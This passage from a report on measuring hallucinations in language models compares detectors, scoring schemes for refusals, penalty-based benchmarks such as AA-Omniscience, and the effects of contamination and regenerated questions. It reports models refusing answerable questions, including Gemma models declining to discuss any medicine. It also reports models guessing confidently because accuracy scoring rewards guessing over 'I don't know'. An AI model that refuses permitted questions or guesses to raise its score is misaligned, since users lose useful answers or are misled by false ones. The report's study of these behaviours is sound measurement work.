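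Replay also worked on RAGTruth, where Volodichev and colleagues' detectors beat the text-only methods by running other models' answers through a small language model. RAGTruth prompts include the supporting document, so the small model has to compare two texts but does not need to know the facts itself. Without a document, a replay detector is limited by what its own model knows. Replay is still the only way to use hidden states on answers from commercial models, whose internal activity is not public. Some of its success may also come from surface cues, since answer length is one of FLaG's seven statistics and predicts errors in many models.

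Methods that need no training avoid the problem of mismatched networks. One of them, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. Its average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.72 on each of Deng and colleagues' eight models. But the tester must be able to query the model that wrote the stored answer, which is impossible if that model has been withdrawn. Semantic entropy may also fail on some models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Three of the six, including semantic entropy, tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

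### How far the ranking depends on the task and the model

Even a detector trained on the model it is tested on may not be the best choice for every task. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Four models wrote their own answers to every dataset, GPT-4o-mini labelled them, and all the detectors worked from the same answers. Detectors that needed training were trained on examples from the same model and dataset, so they did not have to transfer to new ones. The table gives the best detector in each case, with its AUROC.

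| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | PRISM, 0.82 | MIND, 0.78 | SAPLMA, 0.81 | MIND, 0.78 |
| Summaries | PRISM, 0.68 | SelfCheck-NLI, 0.70 | MIND, 0.67 | PRISM, 0.67 |
| Mathematics | MIND, 0.84 | MIND, 0.79 | Self-evaluation, 0.77 | LN-Entropy, 0.83 |
| Code | EigenScore, 0.72 | Self-evaluation, 0.77 | Self-evaluation, 0.65 | SEP, 0.69 |
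| Tool use | SAPLMA, 0.93 | MIND, 0.88 | SAPLMA, 0.90 | SAPLMA, 0.88 |

PRISM, MIND, SAPLMA and SEP learn from hidden states. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true. The other three detectors compare several answers to the same question, using the text, the probabilities or the hidden states.

Detectors trained on hidden states perform best in nearly every setting outside mathematics and code, where no approach is consistently best. Detector rankings for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are similar on question answering (Kendall's tau of 0.72), so a detector that does well on one model will probably do well on the other, but the rankings barely agree on code (tau of 0.11). Changing the task can matter as much as changing the model, since the rankings for question answering and code have a tau of only 0.16 within Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the disagreement on code is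 probably noise, because HumanEval, one of the two coding datasets, has only 164 problems.

Detectors' individual scores can also change a lot between models even when their ranking stays the same. SEP scored 0.81 on question answering by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.65 on the same task by Qwen3-8B. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, scored 0.83 on tool use by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.66 on tool use by Llama-3.2-3B. A user who set either detector's alarm threshold on the first model would get very different results on the second.

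Text-only detectors also do worse when the task changes. Yang and colleagues trained their detector on TriviaQA's short answers and then tested it on continuations of Wikipedia articles, where it scored 0.744, almost the same as perplexity's 0.742. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues changed the model and the type of question together, though both often change at once when people use a detector in practice.

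### How stored errors age

A stored test set contains errors made by the models that wrote its answers. HaluEval contains falsehoods that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, and much of RAGTruth comes from Llama 2. Even if every label remains correct, these sets become less representative as people switch to newer models with different gaps in their knowledge. Bao and colleagues used this argument to justify FaithBench, objecting that earlier evaluations covered too few model families and relied on outdated models.

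Ageing would inflate detectors' scores if older models made more obvious mistakes. Yang and colleagues suggest that they do. Their detector often scored higher on Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 than on newer models, and they think older models write less fluent and less realistic text. Their results for Llama support this. They trained the detector on each of two models and tested it on four datasets. It did better on a Llama 2 model than on Llama-3.1-8B in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

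The Qwen results show the opposite pattern. In 13 of 16 comparisons, the detector did worse on a Qwen 2.5 model than on the newer Qwen3-8B. On one set of questions taken from Google searches, it scored 0.60 on Qwen-2.5-14b and 0.87 on Qwen3-8B. The detector is a Qwen 2.5 model, so it may make the same factual errors as other models of that generation and fail to flag them. Llama 2's errors may be easy to detect because Qwen 2.5 can answer the questions correctly, whether or not the text is fluent. If so, detection depends on the gap in knowledge between the detector and the model that wrote the answers, and an old detector would do poorly on a new model with more knowledge.

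The transfer experiments by Deng, Yang and Ye all used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the evidence does not extend to the most capable systems. A detector that did well in those experiments might still miss the rarer errors of a leading commercial model.

### What renewal would require

The simplest way to renew a stored set is to keep the questions and have current models write new answers, as OpenHalDet does with RAGTruth and HaluEval. Its software generates answers separately from labelling and scoring them, so a tester can add a model without rebuilding the rest. For each new model, the tester still has to collect answers, label them, record any internal signals the detectors need, and retrain the detectors that depend on those signals.

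Computing costs little for small models. Simhi and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics card to build a dataset for a model with 7 billion parameters. Careful labels cost more. Checking 1,000 long answers from each of ten models by hand would cost about $40,000 per round, at the roughly $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid. Short answers with a known reference are much cheaper to label, and a language model can do it if people check a sample, as Ye and colleagues did with a sample of 100.

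Retraining on each new batch of answers may not require labeling all of them. With labels for only 20% of its training answers, FLaG's average AUROC fell from 0.763 to 0.724 on Llama and from 0.736 to 0.702 on Qwen.

Replacing stored answers with new ones also gives up their main advantage, which is that every detector is tested on the same text. If a detector scores 0.85 on last year's answers and 0.78 on this year's, the new errors may be harder to spot or the new labels may be worse. To find out which, the maintainer can have the judge that labeled the new answers relabel a sample of the old ones, then run each detector on both sets. The old set is worth keeping for this purpose even after its errors no longer represent those of current models.

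## What happens to the score when a model declines to answer?

When a tester collects new answers from current models, some replies will say only that the model doesn't know. A multiple-choice test with stored answers usually doesn't allow this reply. If the options for the Olympics question are "Paris" and "Tokyo", the model has to pick one, and the record is the same whether it was nearly certain or guessing at random. The test can't show whether the model would have declined to answer if a user had asked. Adding "I don't know" as an option would help, but the tester would then have to decide how to score it, as testers already must in live tests.

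The way a test scores refusals matters because models differ so much in how often they decline to answer. In the short-answer part of HalluLens, where a program writes the questions from Wikipedia pages, Bang and colleagues found that Mistral Nemo declined 1% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B 83%. Depending on how the tester counts those refusals, Llama-3.1-8B can look far more truthful than GPT-4o or slightly less truthful.

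### Three error rates

Suppose a model answers R questions correctly and W wrongly, and declines D. Testers report its errors in three ways:

- error rate per attempt = W / (R + W);
- guessing rate = W / (W + D), which is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly;
- overall error rate = W / (R + W + D).

All three rates have been called the "hallucination rate". Bang and colleagues use the term for the error rate per attempt, the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it for the guessing rate, and Kalai and colleagues, on OpenAI's website, use it for the overall error rate. The table applies each formula to two models from HalluLens. Both models date from 2024, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic, not how current models perform.

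| | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 83.09% | 4.13% |
| Correct | 8.73% | 52.59% |
| Wrong | 8.18% | 43.28% |
| Error rate per attempt | 48% | 45% |
| Guessing rate | 9% | 91% |
| Overall error rate | 8% | 43% |

A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs the error rate per attempt, which is nearly the same for the two models. The overall error rate comes closest to measuring truthfulness because it counts how often a model gives a false answer across the whole test, and GPT-4o is five times worse on that measure.

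The guessing rate is the proportion of wrong answers among a model's wrong answers and refusals. It leaves out correct answers, so it can make a knowledgeable model look bad. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 refusals has a guessing rate of 80%. Another with 10 right, 40 wrong and 50 refusals has a rate of 44%, although it gave five times as many wrong answers.

All three rates also depend on recognising refusals correctly. In Bang and colleagues' check, their judge, a larger Llama model, correctly identified whether a model had abstained 96.67% of the time. Misjudging about 3% of responses hardly matters for GPT-4o, but it could change the overall error rate by more than a third for a model that is wrong on only 8% of questions and declines most of the rest.

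### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most leaderboards report none of these rates. They rank models by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods confidently.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It proves that a model that imitates well will produce some false statements even if the text contains none. The proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. When false answers far outnumber true ones, the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors.

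For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result mathematically links recognising falsehoods to producing them, although the classifier uses the probabilities the model gives to statements, not its replies when asked whether they are true.

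A model could avoid wrong answers by saying it does not know, and later training could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues think the usual grading discourages this. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while a refusal earns nothing. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than a refusal. Over 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guessed would gain about three points and give about 997 wrong answers.

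"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented content.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, which counts refusals separately, show what accuracy can hide:

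| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On an accuracy leaderboard, the older o4-mini would rank two points higher, despite giving nearly three times as many false answers.

This is good evidence that accuracy is a poor measure of truthfulness. It is weaker evidence that leaderboards cause the guessing, since the two models differ in many other ways, and Kalai and colleagues support their claim with a proof about scores rather than an experiment on training. Reasoning before answering doesn't consistently make models decline more often either. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its o1 reasoning models declined more often than its GPT-4o models, and suggested that they might use their reasoning to notice what they don't know. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, almost never declined.

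### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question come with a confidence target *t*. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

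The expected score for answering is higher than the zero given for declining exactly when *p*, the model's probability of being correct, is greater than the target *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The paper prints 2 for the 0.75 target, which does not fit its own formula. A target of 0 gives ordinary accuracy scoring.

The choice of target can reverse a ranking. With the HalluLens figures, GPT-4o scores higher than Llama-3.1-8B at any target below about 56%, and Llama scores higher above that. At 90%, both score far below zero, so a model that declined every question would beat them. The choice hardly matters for the SimpleQA pair, because gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher at any target above about 4%.

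These calculations assume that the models behave the same way under every target, but the target is put in the prompt so that they can adjust. If the target is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others, whereas a model that knows the target could in principle score best under all of them. A tester could also ask the same questions under several targets and check that the model declines more as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it does not require the model to state a probability.

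Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They also want confidence targets in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software, because they expect a few specialised hallucination tests to have little influence. Artificial Analysis (2025) disagrees in part, arguing that a model should never make up facts but that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in tasks such as coding. This distinction is reasonable where a programmer can run the repaired program to see whether it works, but a reader can't tell that a birthday is wrong just by reading it.

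### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis built its own test around a penalty for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

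The score runs from −100 to 100. Refusals count as zero, and so do partially correct answers, such as "25" when the question asked for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. If a model says it doesn't know but names two people who might be the answer, the grader records a refusal, even if one of them is correct.

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, but the prompt does not state this target. A model that answers only when it is at least 80% sure is following the prompt sensibly, but it gives up points, since an answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn 0.4 points on average.

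At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, having answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% correctly, but its guessing rate was 81%, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong and scored about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% correctly but scored higher, at about −6, because it declined much more often. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but point out that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

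Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, mainly because of its higher accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous best at 39%. It therefore answered about 53% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly.

A year later, the leading scores are around 50, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it revised the test in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows the position at the start of November. The page lists only some of the figures for each model, but the rest follow from the definitions. If N is the score and G the guessing rate, both in percent, then:

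percentage correct = (N + G) / (1 + G / 100)

| Model | Score | Correct | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 48 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 46 or less | under 50% | 2–4% | 4% |

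The guessing rate for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from the firm's October 2026 post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, although it answered fewer questions correctly than either Claude model. Its accuracy is only about six points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, though it was tested on a harder set of questions. It answered about 5% of questions wrongly, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the improvement in score therefore comes from declining questions that the older model would have answered wrongly.

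A model can guess less often without giving fewer correct answers. GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that accuracy did not fall. GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59% was measured on the revised question set, so it does not show that OpenAI's models have started to guess more.

The order of the top three depends heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for each one. Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 would then all score between 56 and 57, too close to rank given the rounding. Fable 5.1 supplies the most correct answers, so someone who can easily check them might prefer it. Carbon would be a better choice when checking is difficult.

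Ranking models by guessing rate alone would be a mistake, because a model can have a low rate without knowing anything. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. When it did not give a correct answer, it almost never gave a wrong one.

### Refusing what the model knows

A model can also be too cautious and withhold answers it would have got right. Bang and colleagues call every refusal on their short-answer task a "false refusal", because the answers are in Wikipedia, which they assume the models saw in training. This probably overstates the problem, since a model may be unable to recall a fact it saw once. When Llama-3.1-8B did attempt an answer, it was wrong almost half the time, so it would presumably have got many of the declined questions wrong too.

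Comparing two models of the same size gives a rough idea of how much refusals lower the score. Llama-3.1-70B declined to answer 52% of the questions, while the later Llama-3.3-70B declined 20%.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The newer model attempted a larger share of the questions, by 32 percentage points. Its share of correct answers was about 10 points higher, and its share of wrong answers was about 22 points higher. If the two models have about the same knowledge, the extra attempts were right about 30% of the time. Those attempts raise the newer model's accuracy but lower its score under a confidence target of 50%.

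A more direct test would be to ask a model for its best guess on the questions it declined. If 80% of the guesses were right, the model was withholding useful knowledge, but if only 10% were right, its caution was justified.

Bang and colleagues also ranked the questions' difficulty by how central their Wikipedia pages are in the network of links, a stand-in for how often a topic appears in training data. The Llama and Claude models declined more often on obscure topics, as expected if refusals reflect ignorance. Llama-3.1-405B had a fairly steady error rate on the questions it attempted, however obscure the topic, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made more errors on obscure topics. Llama-3.1-405B was apparently better at declining questions it would have answered incorrectly.

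### Questions about things that do not exist

A tester doesn't have to guess what a model knows when a question has no true answer. Bang and colleagues used two sets of invented names. For the first, they mixed words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines into 8,000 combinations, such as "Penapis lusitanica", and checked them against databases of real names. For the second, language models invented 1,950 businesses, events and products, and a web search confirmed that the names were unused. The prompts asked for information as though these things were real, and a model failed if its reply treated them as real.

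The scientific and medical names were much harder. GPT-4o accepted 66% of them but only 19% of the businesses, events and products. This may be partly because an unfamiliar Latin name looks much like the names of thousands of real species that little has been written about.

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on this test, so the result can be interpreted only alongside the refusal rate on answerable questions. The table compares the two, using the average over both sets of invented names.

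| Model | Declined answerable questions | Did not accept invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 93% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 58% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 17% |

Llama-3.1-8B has the second-best result on invented things, but it was almost as likely to decline a question about something real as one about something invented. GPT-4o accepted far more inventions but has the widest gap between the two columns, at 54 points. Llama-3.3-70B declined fewer real questions than its predecessor, Llama-3.1-70B, but also accepted more inventions (41% compared with 24%). Its training seems to have made it more willing to answer whether or not it had relevant knowledge.

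The gap only roughly measures how well a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, because the answerable questions ask for a single fact and the unanswerable ones ask for a description. HalluHard avoids this problem by matching questions about real paintings with questions about invented ones.

A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to what it knows. The Gemma models declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented, which this test counts as success. The Claude models, by contrast, often expressed doubt but still supplied a detail. One described an invented plant as a flowering species native to Mexico and added that this was all it could confidently say. The judge has to decide whether such a reply is an abstention or a false statement with a disclaimer.

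## Do newly written questions solve the problem of leaked tests?

Interpreting all the scores in the previous section requires assuming that the model has not seen the test. If its training data contained a question together with the reference answer, the model may answer correctly only because it memorised the pair. Researchers call this contamination. Querying a model live does not prevent it, because the model can still draw on what it has read about an old question when it writes a new reply.

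Contamination usually happens by accident, because developers train models on text from the web, where researchers publish their benchmarks. Deleting exact copies from the training data only partly solves the problem. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) points out that paraphrased or translated questions get past the usual filters, and cites a case in which a model with 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on leaked benchmarks after training on such questions.

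### Signs of a leak

Outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on, so they look for indirect signs that test questions have leaked. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes three checks on MMLU, the general knowledge test. The first searched for matching text and classed 13.8% of 513 questions as contaminated. The second tested whether models could reconstruct missing parts of a question, and flagged 72.5% on average across six models. The third reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, which lowered accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The first two figures are so far apart that neither is a reliable measure of how much has leaked. The third check may overstate the effect of memorisation, since an indirect question can be harder even for a model that was not trained on the original.

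A leak doesn't always raise scores. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination levels between 1% and 45% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models did up to 14% better on contaminated questions in C-Eval and up to 7% better in HellaSwag, but hardly any better in MMLU.

The evidence on TruthfulQA is less direct. Balepur and colleagues found nearly half of its items online, so most recent models have probably read some of them. Bang and colleagues say that the benchmark's inclusion in training data has saturated it, meaning that leading models score too well for it to separate them. But they rely on an earlier study for evidence of the leak and do not measure how much it raised any model's score.

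### Wrong and outdated reference answers

Bang and colleagues examined the items that Llama-3.1-405B got wrong under the stricter form of the probability scoring. They think the model could have been factually right on more than 200 of them, about a quarter of the test. Sometimes the model gave a false option more probability because the option's tone was closer to its own, although it answered acceptably when it could write freely.

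In other cases the problem was the reference answer. One question is which Asian countries have legalised weed, and the reference answer is that recreational use is illegal in all of them. Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the benchmark came out, so the answer was wrong during that period. The question also doesn't say "recreational", so an answer about medical use could be correct. Another question is what "WIKI" stands for. The reference answer is that it doesn't stand for anything, and Llama was marked wrong for explaining that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki". A third is who said that sometimes a cigar is just a cigar. Llama replied that people often attribute the line to Sigmund Freud without solid evidence. This was counted as an error, although it is more informative than the reference answer, "unknown".

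"Saturated" is not quite the right word for a result with more than 200 errors out of 817. But if faults in the test caused many of those errors, little room remains to measure real improvement. Contamination makes this worse by rewarding models that have memorised outdated reference answers over models with current knowledge. A near-perfect score on TruthfulQA would therefore be a reason to suspect memorisation.

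### Rewording a leaked test

Replacing a good benchmark by hand is expensive. GPQA, a set of 448 science questions written by experts, cost more than $120,000, or about $270 per question (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*). Many researchers have therefore tried to reuse old questions by rewording them.

Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of doing this on five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. They started with ten models that had passed three checks for contamination, then contaminated them deliberately. In the mild version, they mixed the benchmark with 20,000 other examples and trained on the mixture once. In the intensive version, they trained on the benchmark alone three times. They then measured two things about each rewritten test:

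- fidelity, the share of questions on which the clean model has the same result (right or wrong) before and after the rewording;
- resistance, the share of reworded questions on which the clean and the contaminated model have the same result.

An unchanged test has perfect fidelity, meaning that it measures the same thing as the original, but it may have poor resistance to leaks. Replacing its questions with ones on an unrelated subject could make it resistant, but it would no longer measure the same thing. Sun and colleagues compare results question by question because averages can hide a change. For example, a model that gets only the first two of five questions right on the old test and only the last two right on the new one scores 40% both times, but its results match only on the third question, which it gets wrong both times.

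The 20 methods included replacing words with synonyms, translating into Chinese or French, adding wrong options, and using the old question as a template for a new one. None was significantly more resistant on all five benchmarks than the unchanged questions, and none did well on both measures. This makes sense for factual questions, because a model that has memorised the answer to a question about cigars can often use it when the question is reworded. Accidental leaks may be easier to counter, because a model probably memorises a benchmark less strongly when it appears once among trillions of words than when the model is trained on it just before the test. Asking about different facts is still safer.

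### How HalluLens writes 5,000 questions

Bang and colleagues automated this for HalluLens. Their program for short questions works in five steps:

1. It takes 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages and sorts them into ten difficulty bins by their centrality in the network of links.
2. It draws 500 pages at random from each bin and one section from each page.
3. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, writes a question that the section fully answers.
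4. In a separate step, the same model answers the question from the section. If it can't, it writes a new question.
5. The program discards questions whose answers are longer than ten words.

Each round has 5,000 questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. Separating the third and fourth steps adds a check, because a question the model cannot answer when given the text is probably unclear or not covered by the text.

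Human annotators read 250 of the HalluLens questions and judged 97.2% of the reference answers correct. They compared each answer only with the passage it came from, which would not reveal an error in Wikipedia or a second correct answer elsewhere. SimpleQA's error rate of about 3% comes from a stricter check, in which annotators had to find each answer themselves. HalluLens therefore probably has a higher share of faulty questions than SimpleQA, even though the two measured error rates are similar.

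Scores varied very little across three rounds, with an average standard deviation of 0.64 points for the refusal rate, 1.01 for the error rate per attempt and 0.56 for the share of correct answers. Drawing 5,000 questions at random would by itself produce differences of about this size, so the bins seem to keep the rounds equally difficult. Scores on HalluLens's test of long answers, which has only 250 prompts per round, vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points for recall.

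The questions are new, but the facts come from Wikipedia pages dated September 2023, which most models were presumably trained on. Bang and colleagues intend this, because by their definition a model hallucinates when it misstates a page it was trained on. They suggest that developers use the version of Wikipedia that matches their training data. The design prevents a model from memorising question-and-answer pairs, but it cannot show how the model handles facts missing from its training data. HalluLens tests that separately, using invented names.

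Results can also depend on which model writes the test, as they did when one model supplied all the invented names of businesses, events and products. Mistral Nemo, for example, was least likely to accept names it had made up itself, though it still accepted 75% of them. Bang and colleagues therefore had three models take turns, with two inventing names and the third combining them. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as one of the three writers did not change the ranking of the models they compared. The Wikipedia questions have no such safeguard, since Llama-3.1-70B wrote all of them. It also judged the answers and was one of the 13 models tested.

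### The same models on old and new questions

HalluLens shows that fresh questions can give steady scores, but not whether those scores differ from scores on old questions. Deniz and colleagues compared the two kinds of questions directly in SSP-Bench. Their "static" baseline is a leaderboard that combines SimpleQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In this report's terms, that baseline is a live evaluation with fixed questions, not a set of stored answers, so SSP-Bench compares old questions with new ones.

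Their generator also starts from Wikipedia, but it adjusts the difficulty over eight iterations. In each iteration, a language model chooses topics, retrieves passages and writes questions. A program removes questions whose answers the passage does not support, and three small models attempt the rest. If the models do too well or too badly on a topic, the generator adjusts the difficulty. Another program then selected 1,281 of the 2,708 remaining questions. It gave most weight to questions on which models disagreed, and also favoured variety, difficulty and difference from the old lists.

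The score is the percentage of questions a model did not answer wrongly, so refusals count as successes. The table shows seven of the 14 models in the main comparison. Deniz and colleagues label some of these models by family, so their "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini and their "Grok 4" is the smaller Grok 4 Fast.

| Model | Old questions | Rank | New questions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 83.9% | 1 | 92.9% | 1 |
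| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.7% | 2 | 92.7% | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.8% | 3 | 91.8% | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 4 | 91.0% | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.7% | 5 | 89.1% | 10 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66.0% | 10 | 90.7% | 6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 33.2% | 14 | 46.4% | 14 |

The top four models kept their places, but the gap between GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast shrank from 17.9 points on the old questions to 2.2 on the new ones. Some narrowing is inevitable when scores approach 100%, but Grok 4 Fast also went from making about 2.1 times as many errors as GPT-5 mini to 1.3 times as many.

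The data do not support the conclusion that GPT-5 mini had seen the old tests and lost its advantage on new ones. Every model scored higher on the new questions, whereas losing memorised answers should lower scores if the questions are equally hard. The new questions must therefore have been easier, which could hide any effect of contamination. To isolate that effect, a tester would need old and new questions on which a model known to be uncontaminated scores equally well.

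The old and new questions also cover different things. The ranking on the new questions agrees fairly well with the rankings on SimpleQA (Kendall's tau of 0.695) and TriviaQA (0.653), which both test factual recall. Its agreement with TruthfulQA is only 0.289, too weak to distinguish from chance with this many models. A generator that takes facts from Wikipedia doesn't replace TruthfulQA, because it doesn't look for misconceptions that a model might repeat. Deniz and colleagues found an extreme case in the safety part of SSP-Bench, where the old and new rankings were unrelated (tau of −0.016) because the old average combined tests of refusal with tests of something else. When the researchers used only the refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670.

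### How much of the movement is noise?

In a larger comparison of 20 models, models moved an average of 3.5 places in the ranking between the old and new questions, and one moved nine. These shifts are hard to interpret without knowing how far models would move between two sets of new questions from the same generator.

Deniz and colleagues ran the generator three times and report a stability of 0.868 for hallucination. Stability is Kendall's tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

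stability = (1 + tau) / 2, so tau = 2 × 0.868 − 1 = 0.736

The tau between the old and new rankings was 0.567. If there are no ties, two rankings put (1 − tau) / 2 of the model pairs in opposite orders. That is about 22% of pairs for old against new questions, and about 13% for two sets of new questions. If the old list is as noisy as a new set, well over half of the reversals between the old and new rankings could come from chance. If the old list gives steadier rankings, the share due to chance would be lower.

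When scores are this close, small differences can move a model many ranks. On the extended table of 24 models, 12 score between 89.0% and 91.1%, and GPT-4o is tied for fourth with two others. Grok 4 Fast rose from 17th on the old questions to joint ninth on the new ones, but it is only four questions out of 1,281 behind fourth place. A shift of several ranks in this part of the table is therefore weak evidence about a model.

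New questions need not produce this much noise. Deniz and colleagues also regenerated the hallucination test, replacing the small models that guide the generator with three stronger ones. The two versions had no questions in common, yet their rankings had a tau of 0.969. Each had about 4,700 questions, more than three times as many as the published test, which probably explains much of the improvement. It would be useful to compare a ranking based on 4,700 questions with the old one. If tau stayed near 0.57, chance in the new test could no longer explain the disagreement.

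### Prompts from real users

*DeepFact* (2026) distinguishes generators from two other kinds of renewable benchmark. Some keep adding questions that current models fail, and others follow events, as RealTime QA has done with questions about each week's news. News questions protect best against leaks, because nobody can train a model on an event that has not happened yet. But a model without a search tool cannot answer them, so they measure access to current information more than the tendency to make things up.

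For *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took the opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a published collection of a million conversations between the public and chatbots. After cleaning, they had 294,333 different prompts, which they grouped by topic. They then used language models to keep prompts that were clear, of general interest and answerable with checkable facts. The final 1,000 prompts include requests for travel plans, medical information and recipes, which Wikipedia-based generators would never produce.

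They chose the prompts that had drawn the most errors from the chatbots in the original conversations. A program split each reply into units, searched the web for evidence and classified every verifiable unit as supported, unsupported or undecidable. The reply's hallucination score was then:

H = (unsupported units + 0.5 × undecidable units) / √(all verifiable units)

A reply with 25 verifiable units, of which 4 are unsupported and 2 undecidable, scores (4 + 2/2) / √25 = 1. A reply four times as long with the same proportion of errors scores (16 + 8/2) / √100 = 2. Because of the square root, the selection favours prompts that lead to long replies. It also favours those for which the web search found little evidence, whether or not the replies were wrong.

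FactBench handles ageing better than TruthfulQA. It stores no reference answers, and the program searches for evidence when the test runs, so its verdicts can change when the facts do. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues planned to add prompts regularly as the collection of conversations grew. But those conversations are public, so a model may have already seen a "new" prompt, and perhaps an earlier chatbot's reply to it. This is less serious than a leaked answer key, since the reply may well be wrong and the model still has to write its own long answer.

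The prompts are grouped by the strength of the chatbots that originally answered them. GPT-4o's share of supported claims was 75.7% on prompts from the strongest group, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 91.6% on those from the weakest. The difficulty of each new batch will therefore depend on which chatbots people were using at the time. If newer chatbots fail on harder prompts, a later batch could lower every model's score even if no model had become less truthful.

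### The costs of replacing the questions

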